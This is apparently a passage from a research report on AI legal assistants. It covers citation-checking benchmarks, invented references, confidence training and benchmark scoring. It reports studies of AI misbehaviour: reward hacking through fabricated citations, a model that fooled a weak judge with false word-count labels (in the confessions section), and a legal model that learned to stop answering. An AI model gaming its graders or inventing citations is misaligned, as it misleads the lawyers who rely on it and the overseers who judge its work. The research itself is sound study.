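The fullest test of automatic checking in law is LePhantomCite, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues. It has 1,300 short texts containing 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 contain errors. Most of the texts are excerpts from real appeal briefs, and the researchers inserted errors of all five kinds into half of these. The other texts are statements about cases written by language models.

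They gave several models a set of search tools and up to 30 steps for each excerpt. The system listed the citations, quotations and claims it had to check, chose a search, updated its list and continued. GPT-5 did best on the 390 excerpts used for testing. Its recall was 82.8%, meaning that it found that share of the errors, compared with 63.1% when it had no tools. Its precision was 47.6%, meaning that just under half of the passages it flagged really contained an error. The F1 score combines the two:

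F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.476 × 0.828 / (0.476 + 0.828) ≈ 0.605

F1 is low if either figure is low, so a system can't get a good score by flagging everything. But F1 weights the two equally, whereas a lawyer would probably accept several false alarms to avoid one missed error.

She would get more false alarms than the benchmark suggests. About a quarter of the benchmark's citations are wrong, so these results imply that GPT-5 flagged roughly 30% of the good ones. If she checks a brief with 40 citations and 6.57% of them are wrong, the rate for GPT-5.1, the system would catch about two of the two or three bad citations and flag about 11 good ones. This estimate is rough because the researchers counted passages, not whole citations. Reviewing about 13 flags is still much less work than reviewing 40 citations, provided she remembers that an unflagged citation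 can be wrong.

Some of the false alarms came from gaps in CourtListener, the free database. The test included 129 correct citations that could not be found there. GPT-5 flagged 24.0% of them as false, while Qwen3.5-27B flagged 65.9%. GPT-5 more often looked elsewhere or left the question open.

Results also depended on the kind of error. GPT-5 found most of the non-existent cases and mismatched names, 82.6% of the altered quotations and 84.0% of the misrepresented holdings, but only 18.2% of the wrong page references. A better model alone would not solve the page-reference problem, because many official page numbers are available only through Westlaw and Lexis.

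GPT-5 took an average of 16.9 steps per excerpt, or about five per citation, so a brief with 40 citations might need around 200. It ran out of steps on 36.7% of the excerpts, often after repeating a search that had already failed. Better software could fix much of that, and GPT-5 is more than a year old. The system also found over ten citation errors that lawyers had made themselves, in briefs from before ChatGPT.

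Checking a claim is easier when the model already has the right court opinion. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models the full text of a New York decision and one claim about it, and asked whether the decision supported the claim, contradicted it or didn't address it. The best models were right up to 97% of the time on 3,396 claims. They were worse at detecting missing support, which is the problem with *Blackwell*, than direct contradictions, and did worst when a claim mentioned a plausible precedent that the decision never cites. Another model wrote the claims, so lawyers' sentences may be harder to judge.

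### Assistants with a built-in search

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and Surani (2024) tested legal research assistants that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters had connected to their own databases. They found that the assistants hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, less often than GPT-4 without a legal database.

Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), the university's own account of the study, explains that an answer failed if it invented a case, described the law wrongly, or described it correctly but cited a source that did not support it. One product presented the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current, although the Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022. The search had returned a real case from the database, but the law in it no longer applied. The products have changed since 2024, so the study's percentages are out of date, but a search can still return a real source that is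 wrong for the question.

*NitiBench+* shows how much the narrower problem of invented citations has shrunk. The researchers checked every section of Thai law that a model cited against a collection of all Thai statutes, including old versions. They counted a section as invented if the law did not exist or had no such section, and excluded citations they could not resolve using the collection. Working from memory, Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited, and Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940. At the other extreme, Nemotron 3 Nano Omni invented 53.0%.

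When the models also had a search tool, the rate of invented citations depended on whether they used it. The 13 proprietary models and two open DeepSeek models searched, and almost none of their citations were invented. Qwen3-8B never searched, and 19.2% of its citations were invented. So a search button doesn't show that the assistant has searched for a particular citation.

The Thai figures cover only whether a section exists, so these results don't mean that legal errors have fallen from 33% to zero since 2024. Even with search, the best model's cited sections matched the court's with an F1 of 0.657, although some of the sections that only the model cited may also have been relevant. About half of the 156,650 Thai decisions the researchers examined cite law that has since changed. Models' answers scored lower when they read today's version of an amended section instead of the one in force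 at the time, even though the section number was right.

### Which items software can check now

| Item | What software can do now | What a person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a case exists and its name matches the citation | Settle it when the database has the case | Search elsewhere for cases it can't find |
| Whether a section of a statute exists | Settle it if the collection of statutes is complete | Make sure it is the version for the right date |
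| The words of a quotation | Compare them exactly with the full text | Read the surrounding passage |
| A page number | Check it only with access to the official page numbers | Look it up on Westlaw or Lexis |
| An academic reference | Find the record and copy the details from it | Search for works the databases don't list |
| Whether a source supports a claim | Give a useful opinion if it has the full text | Read the source and decide |
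| Whether a case is still good law | Little with CourtListener, which doesn't record this | Check the case's history on a commercial service |

An assistant connected to a case database therefore has little excuse for giving the litigator an invented case without a signal. It can look up all six cases before she sees them, correct faulty details from the record, and mark any case it can't find. For a case like *Blackwell*, it can open the opinion and tell her that it found nothing on the rule, though it will sometimes be wrong about whether the opinion addresses it.

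If the assistant can't reach a record, it can judge reliability only from the model's own signals. Low confidence or disagreement between answers is a good reason to check a case first, but high confidence doesn't justify skipping one, because models have repeated false answers consistently and with near certainty.

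## How training produces invented references and how it can teach signalling

Post-training can make models more confident in their wrong answers. Naboulsi's *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* tests whether it also makes them invent more references. "Reward hacking" means scoring well on a measure of quality while doing worse at what it is meant to measure. An invented reference looks as good as a real one to anyone who doesn't look it up, so training that scores answers without checking their sources could reward invention.

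### What happens when a prompt asks for citations

Naboulsi assembled 900 questions, 300 each on US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. In each field, a third of the questions have well-known sources, a third have real but rarely cited ones, and a third have no correct source. Naboulsi then put the questions to twelve open-weight checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in its training. The checkpoints came from three series (two sizes of Tülu 3 and one of OLMo 2), each with a base model trained only to predict text and three post-trained versions.

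Every checkpoint answered each question with four prompts:

- the question alone
- the question and a request for at least two academic citations
- the question and an instruction to admit doubt about whether a source exists instead of guessing
- the question and a request for at least three detailed paragraphs, with no mention of sources

Software looked up the citations in databases, and a language model with web search judged those the databases did not confirm. An answer counted as fabricated if it had at least one invented citation.

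The post-trained models fabricated an estimated 34% of their answers when given only the question. Asking for citations raised this to 74%. In the base models, the same request lowered the rate from 9% to 0.8%.

The base models follow instructions poorly, and when asked for citations they mostly stopped giving any, so the fall in their results doesn't show that they were careful. Qwen2.5-72B, a fourth base model that Naboulsi added later, rose from 47.8% to 71.7%. The rise in the post-trained models is therefore the firmer finding, and it hardly changed when the study grew to 15 checkpoints.

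Length alone doesn't explain why a request for citations leads to more fabrication, though such a request might also produce longer answers with more room for invented sources. A prompt for three paragraphs led to fabrication in about 45% of the post-trained models' answers, 28.4 percentage points below the rate with the request for citations. The gap was still 12.6 points under the scoring method that Naboulsi had registered in advance, which counted any citation the databases confirmed as real. The 28.4-point figure comes from rechecking most of those confirmed citations, after a hand check found that 8 of 20 were invented.

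Asking for citations raised fabrication most, partly because it led to more citations, and each extra citation is another chance to invent one. Answers averaged 1.48 citations when the prompt asked for them and 0.97 when it asked for three paragraphs. The litigator who asks for six cases is making this kind of request.

### What happens when the prompt permits doubt

The third prompt told the models that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. The table shows the share of answers with an invented citation, for base and post-trained models together.

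| Type of question | Question alone | Citations requested | Doubt permitted | Three paragraphs requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known source | 16.2% | 44.9% | 11.4% | 13.8% |
| Rarely cited source | 29.4% | 50.9% | 8.2% | 30.3% |
| No correct source | 55.0% | 60.8% | 13.9% | 68.1% |

One sentence in the prompt cut fabrication by roughly three quarters on the two harder types of question. It also cut the share of answers with any citation from 67.7% to 31.9%, and the published rates don't show how many correct citations the models left out along with the invented ones. The instruction helped some models far more than others, as a similar one did in the test by Chen and colleagues. The prompt didn't ask for citations, so the study can't show how well the sentence would work at the end of a request for six cases.

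### Whether reward causes the invention

Naboulsi registered a more specific prediction before querying any model. If models invent references only because they can't recall real ones, they should behave similarly on questions with rarely cited sources and on questions with no source. If training rewards invention, fabrication should instead rise most steeply where a real source exists but the model is unlikely to know it.

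That prediction failed because fabrication rose about as fast on questions with well-known sources as on questions with rarely cited ones, where it went from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final versions. The design had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With 15 checkpoints, the chance was 83%, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

The timing of the rise also counts against reward as the main cause. Most of the increase came during supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, when these models learned to imitate example answers and had not yet learned from any preference or reward. The odds of fabrication were about ten times the base model's after that stage and about 17 times after the next, which trains on preferences between answers. The last stage did not raise them further.

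Naboulsi offers a rival explanation, that the model is simply following instructions. A post-trained model asked for two citations produces two, whether or not it has learned any. Telling the two explanations apart would require changing the reward during training and comparing the results, which this study didn't do.

The study shows how a careless reward could make invented references more common. Naboulsi built a simple scoring model that used only surface features, such as the number of citations and whether they had plausible authors and journals. It scored the post-trained model's answer higher than the base model's in 85.8% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, the figure fell to 51.6%, almost chance. A reward like this would mainly encourage more citations, with no penalty for inventing them.

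The percentages are less certain than the differences between prompts. In a hand check, the judging model was right 80% of the time when it labelled a citation fabricated, and it missed 22% of the fabricated citations. The author alone supplied all the human labels. The study also tested no frontier models (the largest model had 72 billion parameters), so the results can't show how GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would respond to the same prompts.

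### What training has to work with

Training can teach a model to signal doubt about a citation only if something in the model separates real citations from invented ones. The general truthfulness detector in Naboulsi's study could not tell them apart, but a second detector, trained on the internal activity of Tülu 3 8B as it wrote citations, had an AUROC of 0.886 on citations from new questions. An estimate of each question's difficulty scored little better than chance, so the second detector wasn't just recognising hard questions.

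The result suggests that a model can contain useful information about its citations that doesn't appear in its answer. This doesn't mean that the model knows which citations are fake, and the result comes from one small model that Naboulsi had compressed to fit on a desktop computer.

### Why rewarding only correct answers favours guessing

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program gives each one a score called a reward, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A common reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

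This is the scoring rule for withholding a case with *k* = 0, so guessing scores higher on average than abstaining. Case F, the weakest of the litigator's six, had a 40% chance of being correct, so supplying it scores 0.4 on average and withholding it scores 0. The reward also doesn't depend on how the model words its answer, so the model isn't penalized for saying "I am certain" when it is wrong.

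Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that stated confidence matters. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. With *c* = 1 for a correct answer and *c* = 0 for a wrong one:

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

The second term is the squared error that the Brier score averages. If the answer has a probability *p* of being correct, the average reward is:

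*p* − [*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²] = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The model controls *q*, and the average reward is highest when *q* = *p*. For case F, the possible reports would earn:

| Stated confidence | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 |
| 40% | 0.16 |
| 70% | 0.07 |
| 90% | −0.09 |
| 100% | −0.20 |

An honest report earns *p*², so the model also gains by finding a better case. A case with a 95% chance of being correct would earn 0.90.

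Both parts of the formula are necessary. With the squared-error penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it was sure was wrong and stating 0% confidence. Under the combined reward, that answer earns 0, less than the 0.16 for an honest attempt at case F.

Damani and colleagues point out that a logarithmic penalty, another standard way of scoring probabilities, can score a deliberately wrong answer above an honest one. For case F, an honest report would then average about 0.40 − 0.67 = −0.27, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would still score 0.

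This reward does not teach a model to withhold citations. Because *p*² is never below zero, a doubtful citation with an honest probability always scores at least as well as no citation. The reward teaches the behaviour proposed in the third view, and a developer who wants the assistant to withhold doubtful citations would have to add a cut-off.

### How well confidence training works

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack the information it needed. They tested it on similar questions and on six other sets covering general knowledge, mathematics, science and common sense.

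Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, with answers sorted into ten bands of confidence, so lower is better.

| Measure | Before training | Reward for correctness only | Reward with confidence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, similar questions | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error, similar questions | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUROC, similar questions | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
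| Accuracy, other subjects | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, other subjects | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUROC, other subjects | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

On questions like those in training, the penalty almost eliminated the calibration error with very little loss of accuracy. On other subjects the error was still 0.21, less than half of what ordinary training left. Damani and colleagues also found that the model could still give high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other. The developer of a legal assistant should therefore expect to train on legal citations, and perhaps on each area of law, instead of relying on calibration learned on other subjects.

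The AUROC results are more modest. A score just under 0.7 would help the litigator decide which case to read first, but many false cases would still rank above real ones.

Telling a model to think about its uncertainty reduced calibration error much less than training it with the penalty. With the correctness-only reward, the instruction lowered the error on similar questions from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the penalty reached 0.09 even when it skipped reasoning about its uncertainty, and its answers were then less than half as long.

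A later paper, *RL-ARC* (October 2026), also subtracts the squared error from the reward for a correct answer, with the aim of improving calibration without losing much accuracy.

Damani and colleagues did not test their method on citations. It should work well for checking whether a citation exists, because a case database can be used instead of a human marker. A database can't so easily show whether the case supports the claim, and a model trained only on existence would learn to give *Blackwell* high confidence.

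### Matching hedges to the model's own confidence

A number isn't the only way to express doubt. Other researchers have tried to make a model's ordinary wording match its internal confidence, which they usually measure by agreement across repeated answers. If 9 out of 10 agree, the model should sound fairly sure. Researchers call this match "faithfulness":

faithfulness = 1 − average |how sure the wording sounds − share of repeated answers that agree|

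The score is an average over all levels of confidence. A model that always sounds certain, or hedges at random, scores about 0.5, and a perfect match scores 1.

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on ten sets of questions. Without instructions about uncertainty, the models scored about 0.5 or lower and often sounded certain even when their repeated answers disagreed. Asking them to express uncertainty helped somewhat, and the exact wording of the request made little difference.

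*MetaFaith* improves a model's prompts without training it. One model writes instructions that tell another to reflect on how sure it is and to express that in its answer. This improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and 83% of the time human judges preferred the results to those from simply asking for uncertainty. A law firm could use such a prompt with a commercial model it can't retrain.

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, did retrain the model. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, works as follows:

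1. Ask the model each training question ten times.
2. For each answer, count how many of the others don't contradict it.
3. Pick a hedge from a fixed list. Agreement between 40% and 55% gets "possible", for example, and agreement between 80% and 90% gets "very likely".
4. Have another model work the hedge into the answer.
5. Train the original model on the rewritten answers.

After training, the model hedges in a single answer, without having to be asked ten times. One trained model's answer was, "It is very likely that Woody Allen was the director of Anything Else."

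Across three small open models, faithfulness rose from 0.52–0.53 to 0.71–0.79, whereas prompting alone reached at most 0.59. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points for the model that Eikema and colleagues tested on three sets of questions. With the fixed list, models also don't have to choose a phrase to express a number, which they do badly. But the tests used short factual questions with one claim per answer, which are much simpler than a paragraph of legal argument.

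The more serious limit is that neither method checks the answer against an outside record, so a faithful hedge can still be wrong. If a model names the same false case all ten times, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning trains it to write "It is certain". Huang and colleagues found that post-trained models often repeat their most confident errors in this way.

The two goals can also conflict. Liu, Yona and colleagues tried three existing methods for bringing a model's confidence closer to its accuracy, and two of them made its wording much less faithful. On one set of questions, GPT-4o-mini's faithfulness score fell from 0.57 to 0.13 with one method and to 0.21 with the other. Accuracy is the better target for citations, because software can look up the answer.

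*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes another approach, which leaves the model unchanged and rewrites the hedges in its answers. The paper warns that the rewritten hedges can only be as good as the confidence signal behind them, and that the most robust signal tested requires the model to answer the same question several times, which takes a lot of computation.

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) found that most models hedge poorly by default and that training improves this, but also that people vary considerably in how much doubt they infer from the same phrase. A model could therefore use "likely" consistently and still mislead a lawyer who reads it as "almost certainly".

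### Training a model to report its own shortcuts

OpenAI has tested a second output, called a "confession", that comes after the answer. Barak, Wu and colleagues explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (2026) that it lists what a good answer should have done, whether the answer did it, and any uncertainties or judgement calls. The confession gets a separate reward that depends only on its honesty, so admitting a shortcut doesn't reduce the reward for the answer.

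The researchers expect this to work because an honest admission is usually easier to produce and check than a good answer. They tested this with a weak judge. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. As training went on, the judge became worse at detecting failures. The same judge scored the confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%. In one confession, the model reported that it had labelled the sentences but had not met the word counts.

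In later tests on other kinds of misbehaviour, training made the model much more likely to state outright in its confession that its answer had failed a requirement, where an untrained model might only have expressed uncertainty. Results varied, and one test appeared to show a decline.

A confession could help with citations when it covers what the model did. If the litigator asked for verified cases and the assistant had no database, the assistant could confess that it had verified none of them. It could also confess to relying on a summary instead of the opinion. Where a search log exists, software can establish some of this more reliably, but a log can't show that the model ignored half of the instructions.

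Confessions are less promising for identifying the false case among the six. Barak and colleagues report that they fail more often when the model was confused than when it deliberately took a shortcut. A confession may therefore miss a false case that the model produced by merging two real ones. It also comes after the answer, so in a legal assistant it would have the same weakness as any separate list of warnings, unless software used it to add marks to the draft.

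### A legal model that stopped answering

A badly designed reward can also produce a model that gives no answer. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, deliberately trained Qwen3-8B to sound like a lawyer. The reward was based on counts of citations, legal jargon and words, regardless of whether the answer was right. They tested the model on 320 yes-or-no legal questions, and it had to end each response with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No".

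| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Correct, when it answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Average citations | 0.06 | 0.61 |

The researchers call this "strategic abstention" and show mathematically why it could earn a high reward. The reward had no penalty for leaving a question unanswered, so a long essay without a conclusion scored as well as the same essay with one. A bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1, while the model's responses averaged about 1.0 in the second half of training.

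It isn't clear that the model learned to avoid answering. Sahoo and Shenk limited each response to 256 tokens (small pieces of text), but the reward kept rising for responses longer than that. By the end of training, responses filled the whole limit, and because the required answer came last, many may have been cut off before reaching it. The researchers say they can't tell the two explanations apart without repeating the test with a higher limit. The rise in accuracy when the model did answer is also weak evidence, because it is based on only about 35 answers.

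Even if the model did learn to avoid answering, it didn't abstain in a way that would help the litigator. It produced several paragraphs of legal language that a busy person could mistake for an answer, with no warning that it couldn't answer reliably.

Sahoo and Shenk suggest three changes to the reward. It could include a term for correct answers, which at the scores above would need to add more than about 2 points to make a short correct answer competitive. It could subtract points when there is no answer. It could also count only citations that a case database confirms. Checking only the format of case names would not have helped, because all 12 names that Sahoo and Shenk extracted from one set of the trained model's responses passed such a check, including "Boxx v. Long", which appeared five times.

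### A proposal for rewarding useful flags

None of these methods directly trains a model to flag the particular citations that are likely to be wrong, which is what the litigator most needs. Their results suggest how a reward for doing so might work, but the design proposed below still needs testing.

The reward would need a checked label for each citation. Database lookups are easy to run, but a model trained on them would learn to copy their mistakes. For example, if training treated every citation missing from CourtListener as false, the model would learn to flag cases that appear only on Westlaw or Lexis. When software can't determine whether a citation is real, a person with access to those services should check it, or it should have no effect on the reward. Lawyers would also have to read a sample of the opinions, so that the training includes real cases cited for rules they don't contain.

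A correct flag should never earn points by itself, because the model could then gain points by inventing a case and flagging it. A flagged false citation should lose fewer points than an unflagged one, but should still score worse than a blank. Real, relevant cases must also earn points, or the model could avoid every penalty by citing nothing.

Training needs to penalise false alarms, but the right penalty is hard to set. Suppose a false alarm wastes two minutes and a missed error does as much harm as losing an hour. Flagging a citation is then worthwhile whenever the chance that it is false exceeds 2/62, or about 3%. If 6.57% of a model's citations are false and it cannot tell which, it would do best by flagging all of them. The penalty therefore has to reflect the lawyer's reduced attention to later flags as well as the wasted minutes.

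Training examples with deadlines could penalize unnecessary flags without anyone having to choose the size of the penalty. Suppose a brief has 40 citations, three of them false, and a simulated reader checks flagged citations in random order until time runs out. The reward depends on how many false citations the reader finds.

| Flags in the draft | Found with time for 6 checks | Found with time for 40 checks |
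|---|---|---|
| All 40 citations | 0.45 | 3 |
| 8 citations, including 2 of the 3 false ones | 1.5 | 2 |

If the litigator has time for only six checks, selective flags work better than flagging all 40 citations, because each false alarm uses up time she could have spent on a false citation. Flagging all 40 works better if she has time to check everything. A model trained on both kinds of example could learn to adjust its flags to the time she says she has. The examples should also include readers who skip some flags, because real lawyers will do the same.

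Developers should be careful about mixing this reward with ratings from ordinary users. The experiments by Nahar and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues suggest that these users would mark down refusals and hedges, so a model trained on their ratings may stop flagging. A rating from a lawyer who has already checked the citations would be a much better guide to whether a flag was useful.

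## How to evaluate an assistant's signals

Developers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule, to compare models and decide which to release. The scoring rule therefore influences how an assistant handles a case it can't verify. Most benchmarks report accuracy, the share of all questions a model answers correctly, so a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero.

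### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this scoring helps hallucination survive post-training because it sets *k* = 0 in the rule for withholding a case, which always favours a guess. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user scores 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations scores 5 or 6. So an honest "I don't know" can score lower than a partly invented answer.

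*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the argument, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two rows of the table apply the scoring rule to the published rates.

| Measure | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
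| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty for errors | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Points per 100 questions, errors lose 1 point | −4.8 | −56.2 |

o4-mini scores higher on accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers as the other model. If each wrong answer loses more than about 0.08 points, o4-mini falls behind, and an error in a court filing should lose far more than that.

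Even with a search tool, a model scored on accuracy does better by guessing whenever the search finds nothing useful.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Deducting points for errors is an old remedy. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the size of the deduction in the question, which they call an "open rubric". They tested penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points, which correspond to answering only when the chance of being right is above 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%, respectively.

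The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use. A wrong guess about what an acronym means usually does less harm than a wrong figure for how much weight a lift can carry. Stating the penalty in the question lets the same model guess freely in a quiz and abstain in a legal brief. Without that information, a model whose level of caution suits one penalty will do badly under another.

When the researchers told both OpenAI models that only correct answers would count, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini was less accurate in the first test because it abstained more often, not because it was less able to answer correctly.

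They also tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. A model answered each question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. It gave the first answer if they were and abstained if they weren't. The table shows average scores, where 1 would mean every answer was right.

| Model | Accuracy with no rubric, without → with the method | Score with a stated 1-point penalty, without → with the method |
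|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The method cut errors for all four models, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for each one. When the penalty was stated, the method improved every score. It also improved scores slightly when the stated penalty was zero, but in that test the models chose the better of their two answers instead of abstaining, so the result doesn't show that abstaining can raise accuracy.

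Without the method, all four models scored below zero at stated penalties of 3 and 9, so a model that declined every question would have scored higher. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough, and the *k* of 10 used earlier for the litigator is even stricter.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold. The litigator asks for six cases and doesn't say that each must have a 91% chance of being right. The maker of a legal product could add the threshold to the product's standing instructions, but a benchmark would still have to test whether a model can work out the stakes when nobody states them.

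An open rubric also sorts every response into correct, wrong or abstained, with no category for hedged answers. Some benchmarks separately score how well calibrated a model's stated confidence is, but Kalai and colleagues point out that wrong answers given with 0% confidence would count as perfectly calibrated. A benchmark for hedged citations should therefore report both how many citations are false and how closely the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

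### Benchmarks that credit abstention

A model should abstain when it has no access to the answer, such as the current time when it has no clock, and when an answer exists that it can't recall. *I-CALM* (2026) explains that much of the research on abstention covers questions that are unanswerable, unsupported or incomplete. The litigator's request usually has an answer, so the assistant has to recognise when it can't recall the cases.

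Scoring the second situation is harder because the right behaviour depends on what each model knows. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) calls this an open problem for benchmark design. It lists AbstentionBench among the tests that measure abstention or related behaviour, but notes that declining is not scored separately on a leaderboard that ranks models. It recommends reporting a model's abstention rate alongside its accuracy for each type of problem.

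*KGHaluBench* (2026) shows that models with equal accuracy can hallucinate at very different rates. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave descriptions that matched the facts for 38.8% of the people and things in its questions. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama abstained much more often. Three other models, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, declined to answer about half of the questions or more. The paper recommends that a model that abstains also tell users where to find reliable information, but a score that only counts abstentions doesn't measure whether it does.

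The Omniscience Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, takes abstention into account when ranking models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the index's 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in six fields, including law and health. One question is which 2020 Privy Council case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Models answer without tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident.

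Omniscience Index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

Partly correct answers and abstentions score zero, and the index runs from −100 to 100. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero when the benchmark launched in November 2025. The table shows four of the 36. The wrong-answer rates and some of the scores are estimates from published percentages. The last column shows what each model would have scored if each error had lost 10 points.

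| Model | Correct | Wrong | Index | Points per 100 questions, errors lose 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 4.8 | −276 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | About 0 | −351 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | −10 | −455 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | −6 | −202 |

Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index of all 36 models. But if each error loses more than about 2 points, Claude 4.5 Haiku overtakes it because it abstained more often, even though it answered less than half as many questions correctly. A law firm choosing a model should therefore recalculate the ranking with its own penalty for errors. Newer models have replaced all four in the table, so it is useful for showing how the scoring works but not for choosing an assistant in December 2026.

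A model that declined every question would have scored zero and placed fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this but say it matters little in practice because every model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions. The problem is worse with the Misleading Answer Rate, which gives a perfect score to a model that never names a case.

### Being right every time

A benchmark usually reports an average over separate questions, but the litigator needs every citation in her brief to be right. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *Humanity's First Exam*, using 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in families of four close variants.

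The best five of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

Much of that fall follows from simple arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it would get four answers in a row right 89% of the time, all six of the litigator's citations right 83% of the time, and all 40 citations in a long brief right only 30% of the time.

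We can learn little about legal research from the percentages, because 73% of the wrong answers came from problems with visual perception. But the method would work well there. A tester could request the same brief several times, wording the request slightly differently each time, and check whether the assistant always flags the same false case. If it flags the case in only three of four drafts, the litigator may be working from the one without the warning.

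### Measuring the lawyer and the assistant together

All these benchmarks stop when the model has answered. They can't show whether the litigator reads a flag, believes it, has time to act on it or finds the error when she looks. The outcome depends on both of them, and four measures would cover most of it:

- **Errors left:** the number of false or misrepresented citations in the document she files.
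- **Minutes spent:** the time from receiving the draft to filing, including time spent finding replacements.
- **Correct items discarded:** real, relevant cases that the assistant withheld or she deleted, and that she did not recover.
- **Checks on the right items:** the share of bad citations she checked, and the share of her checks that went to bad citations.

An assistant can do well on any one of these measures and still be useless. If it refuses every request, it adds no errors to the brief, and if it never raises a doubt, it takes up none of the lawyer's time. Her checks need their own measure because she may check only citations that were correct and still file a clean brief by luck.

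Researchers may also want to know how much of the work people hand over to the assistant. Many studies count how often people accept its answer, which works for a single yes-or-no question but not for two hours of drafting, searching and rewriting. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, propose a measure for longer tasks:

offloading score = (*m* − *n*) / *m*

Here *n* is the number of steps the person took with AI, and *m* is an estimate of how many steps an average person would have needed without it. Suppose the litigator took 10 steps, two of them with the assistant, and those two would have been 12 steps without it. Then *n* is 10, *m* is 8 + 12 = 20, and her score is 0.5.

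The researchers tested the measure on 40 experienced freelance programmers who built small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Software recorded their keystrokes, mouse actions and screens, and GPT-5.2 estimated the steps they would have taken without AI. People rated over 85% of a sample of those steps as plausible.

| Measure | One hour | Four hours | p-value |
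|---|---|---|---|
| Offloading score | 0.451 | 0.308 | 0.018 |
| Share of AI code kept | 0.152 | 0.052 | 0.072 |
| Self-reported mental load | 3.63 | 3.56 | 0.881 |

Programmers given one hour also reused the AI's output directly in 25.6% of their labelled interactions, compared with 11.9% for those given four hours, and rejected it less often (15.6% against 22.8%). This fits the pathologists' greater reliance on AI during a countdown. But Padmakumar and colleagues assumed, based on earlier research, that time pressure increases reliance, and they used that assumption to judge whether their measure worked. The study is therefore better evidence for the measure than for the effect of deadlines.

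A high score isn't necessarily bad. If the assistant looks up all six citations in a case database, the litigator has handed over a tedious job that software does well. In the programming study, people with higher scores tended to understand their code less well, but the correlation was weak (−0.145). It strengthened to −0.44 when the researchers excluded a group who relied heavily on AI and still understood their code. The researchers identified that group from the results, so the stronger figure is tentative.

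The score also counts steps, not minutes or errors, so reading a long opinion might count the same as pasting a citation. The score could help explain why one group of lawyers left more errors than another, but it can't replace counting the errors.

### A worked comparison

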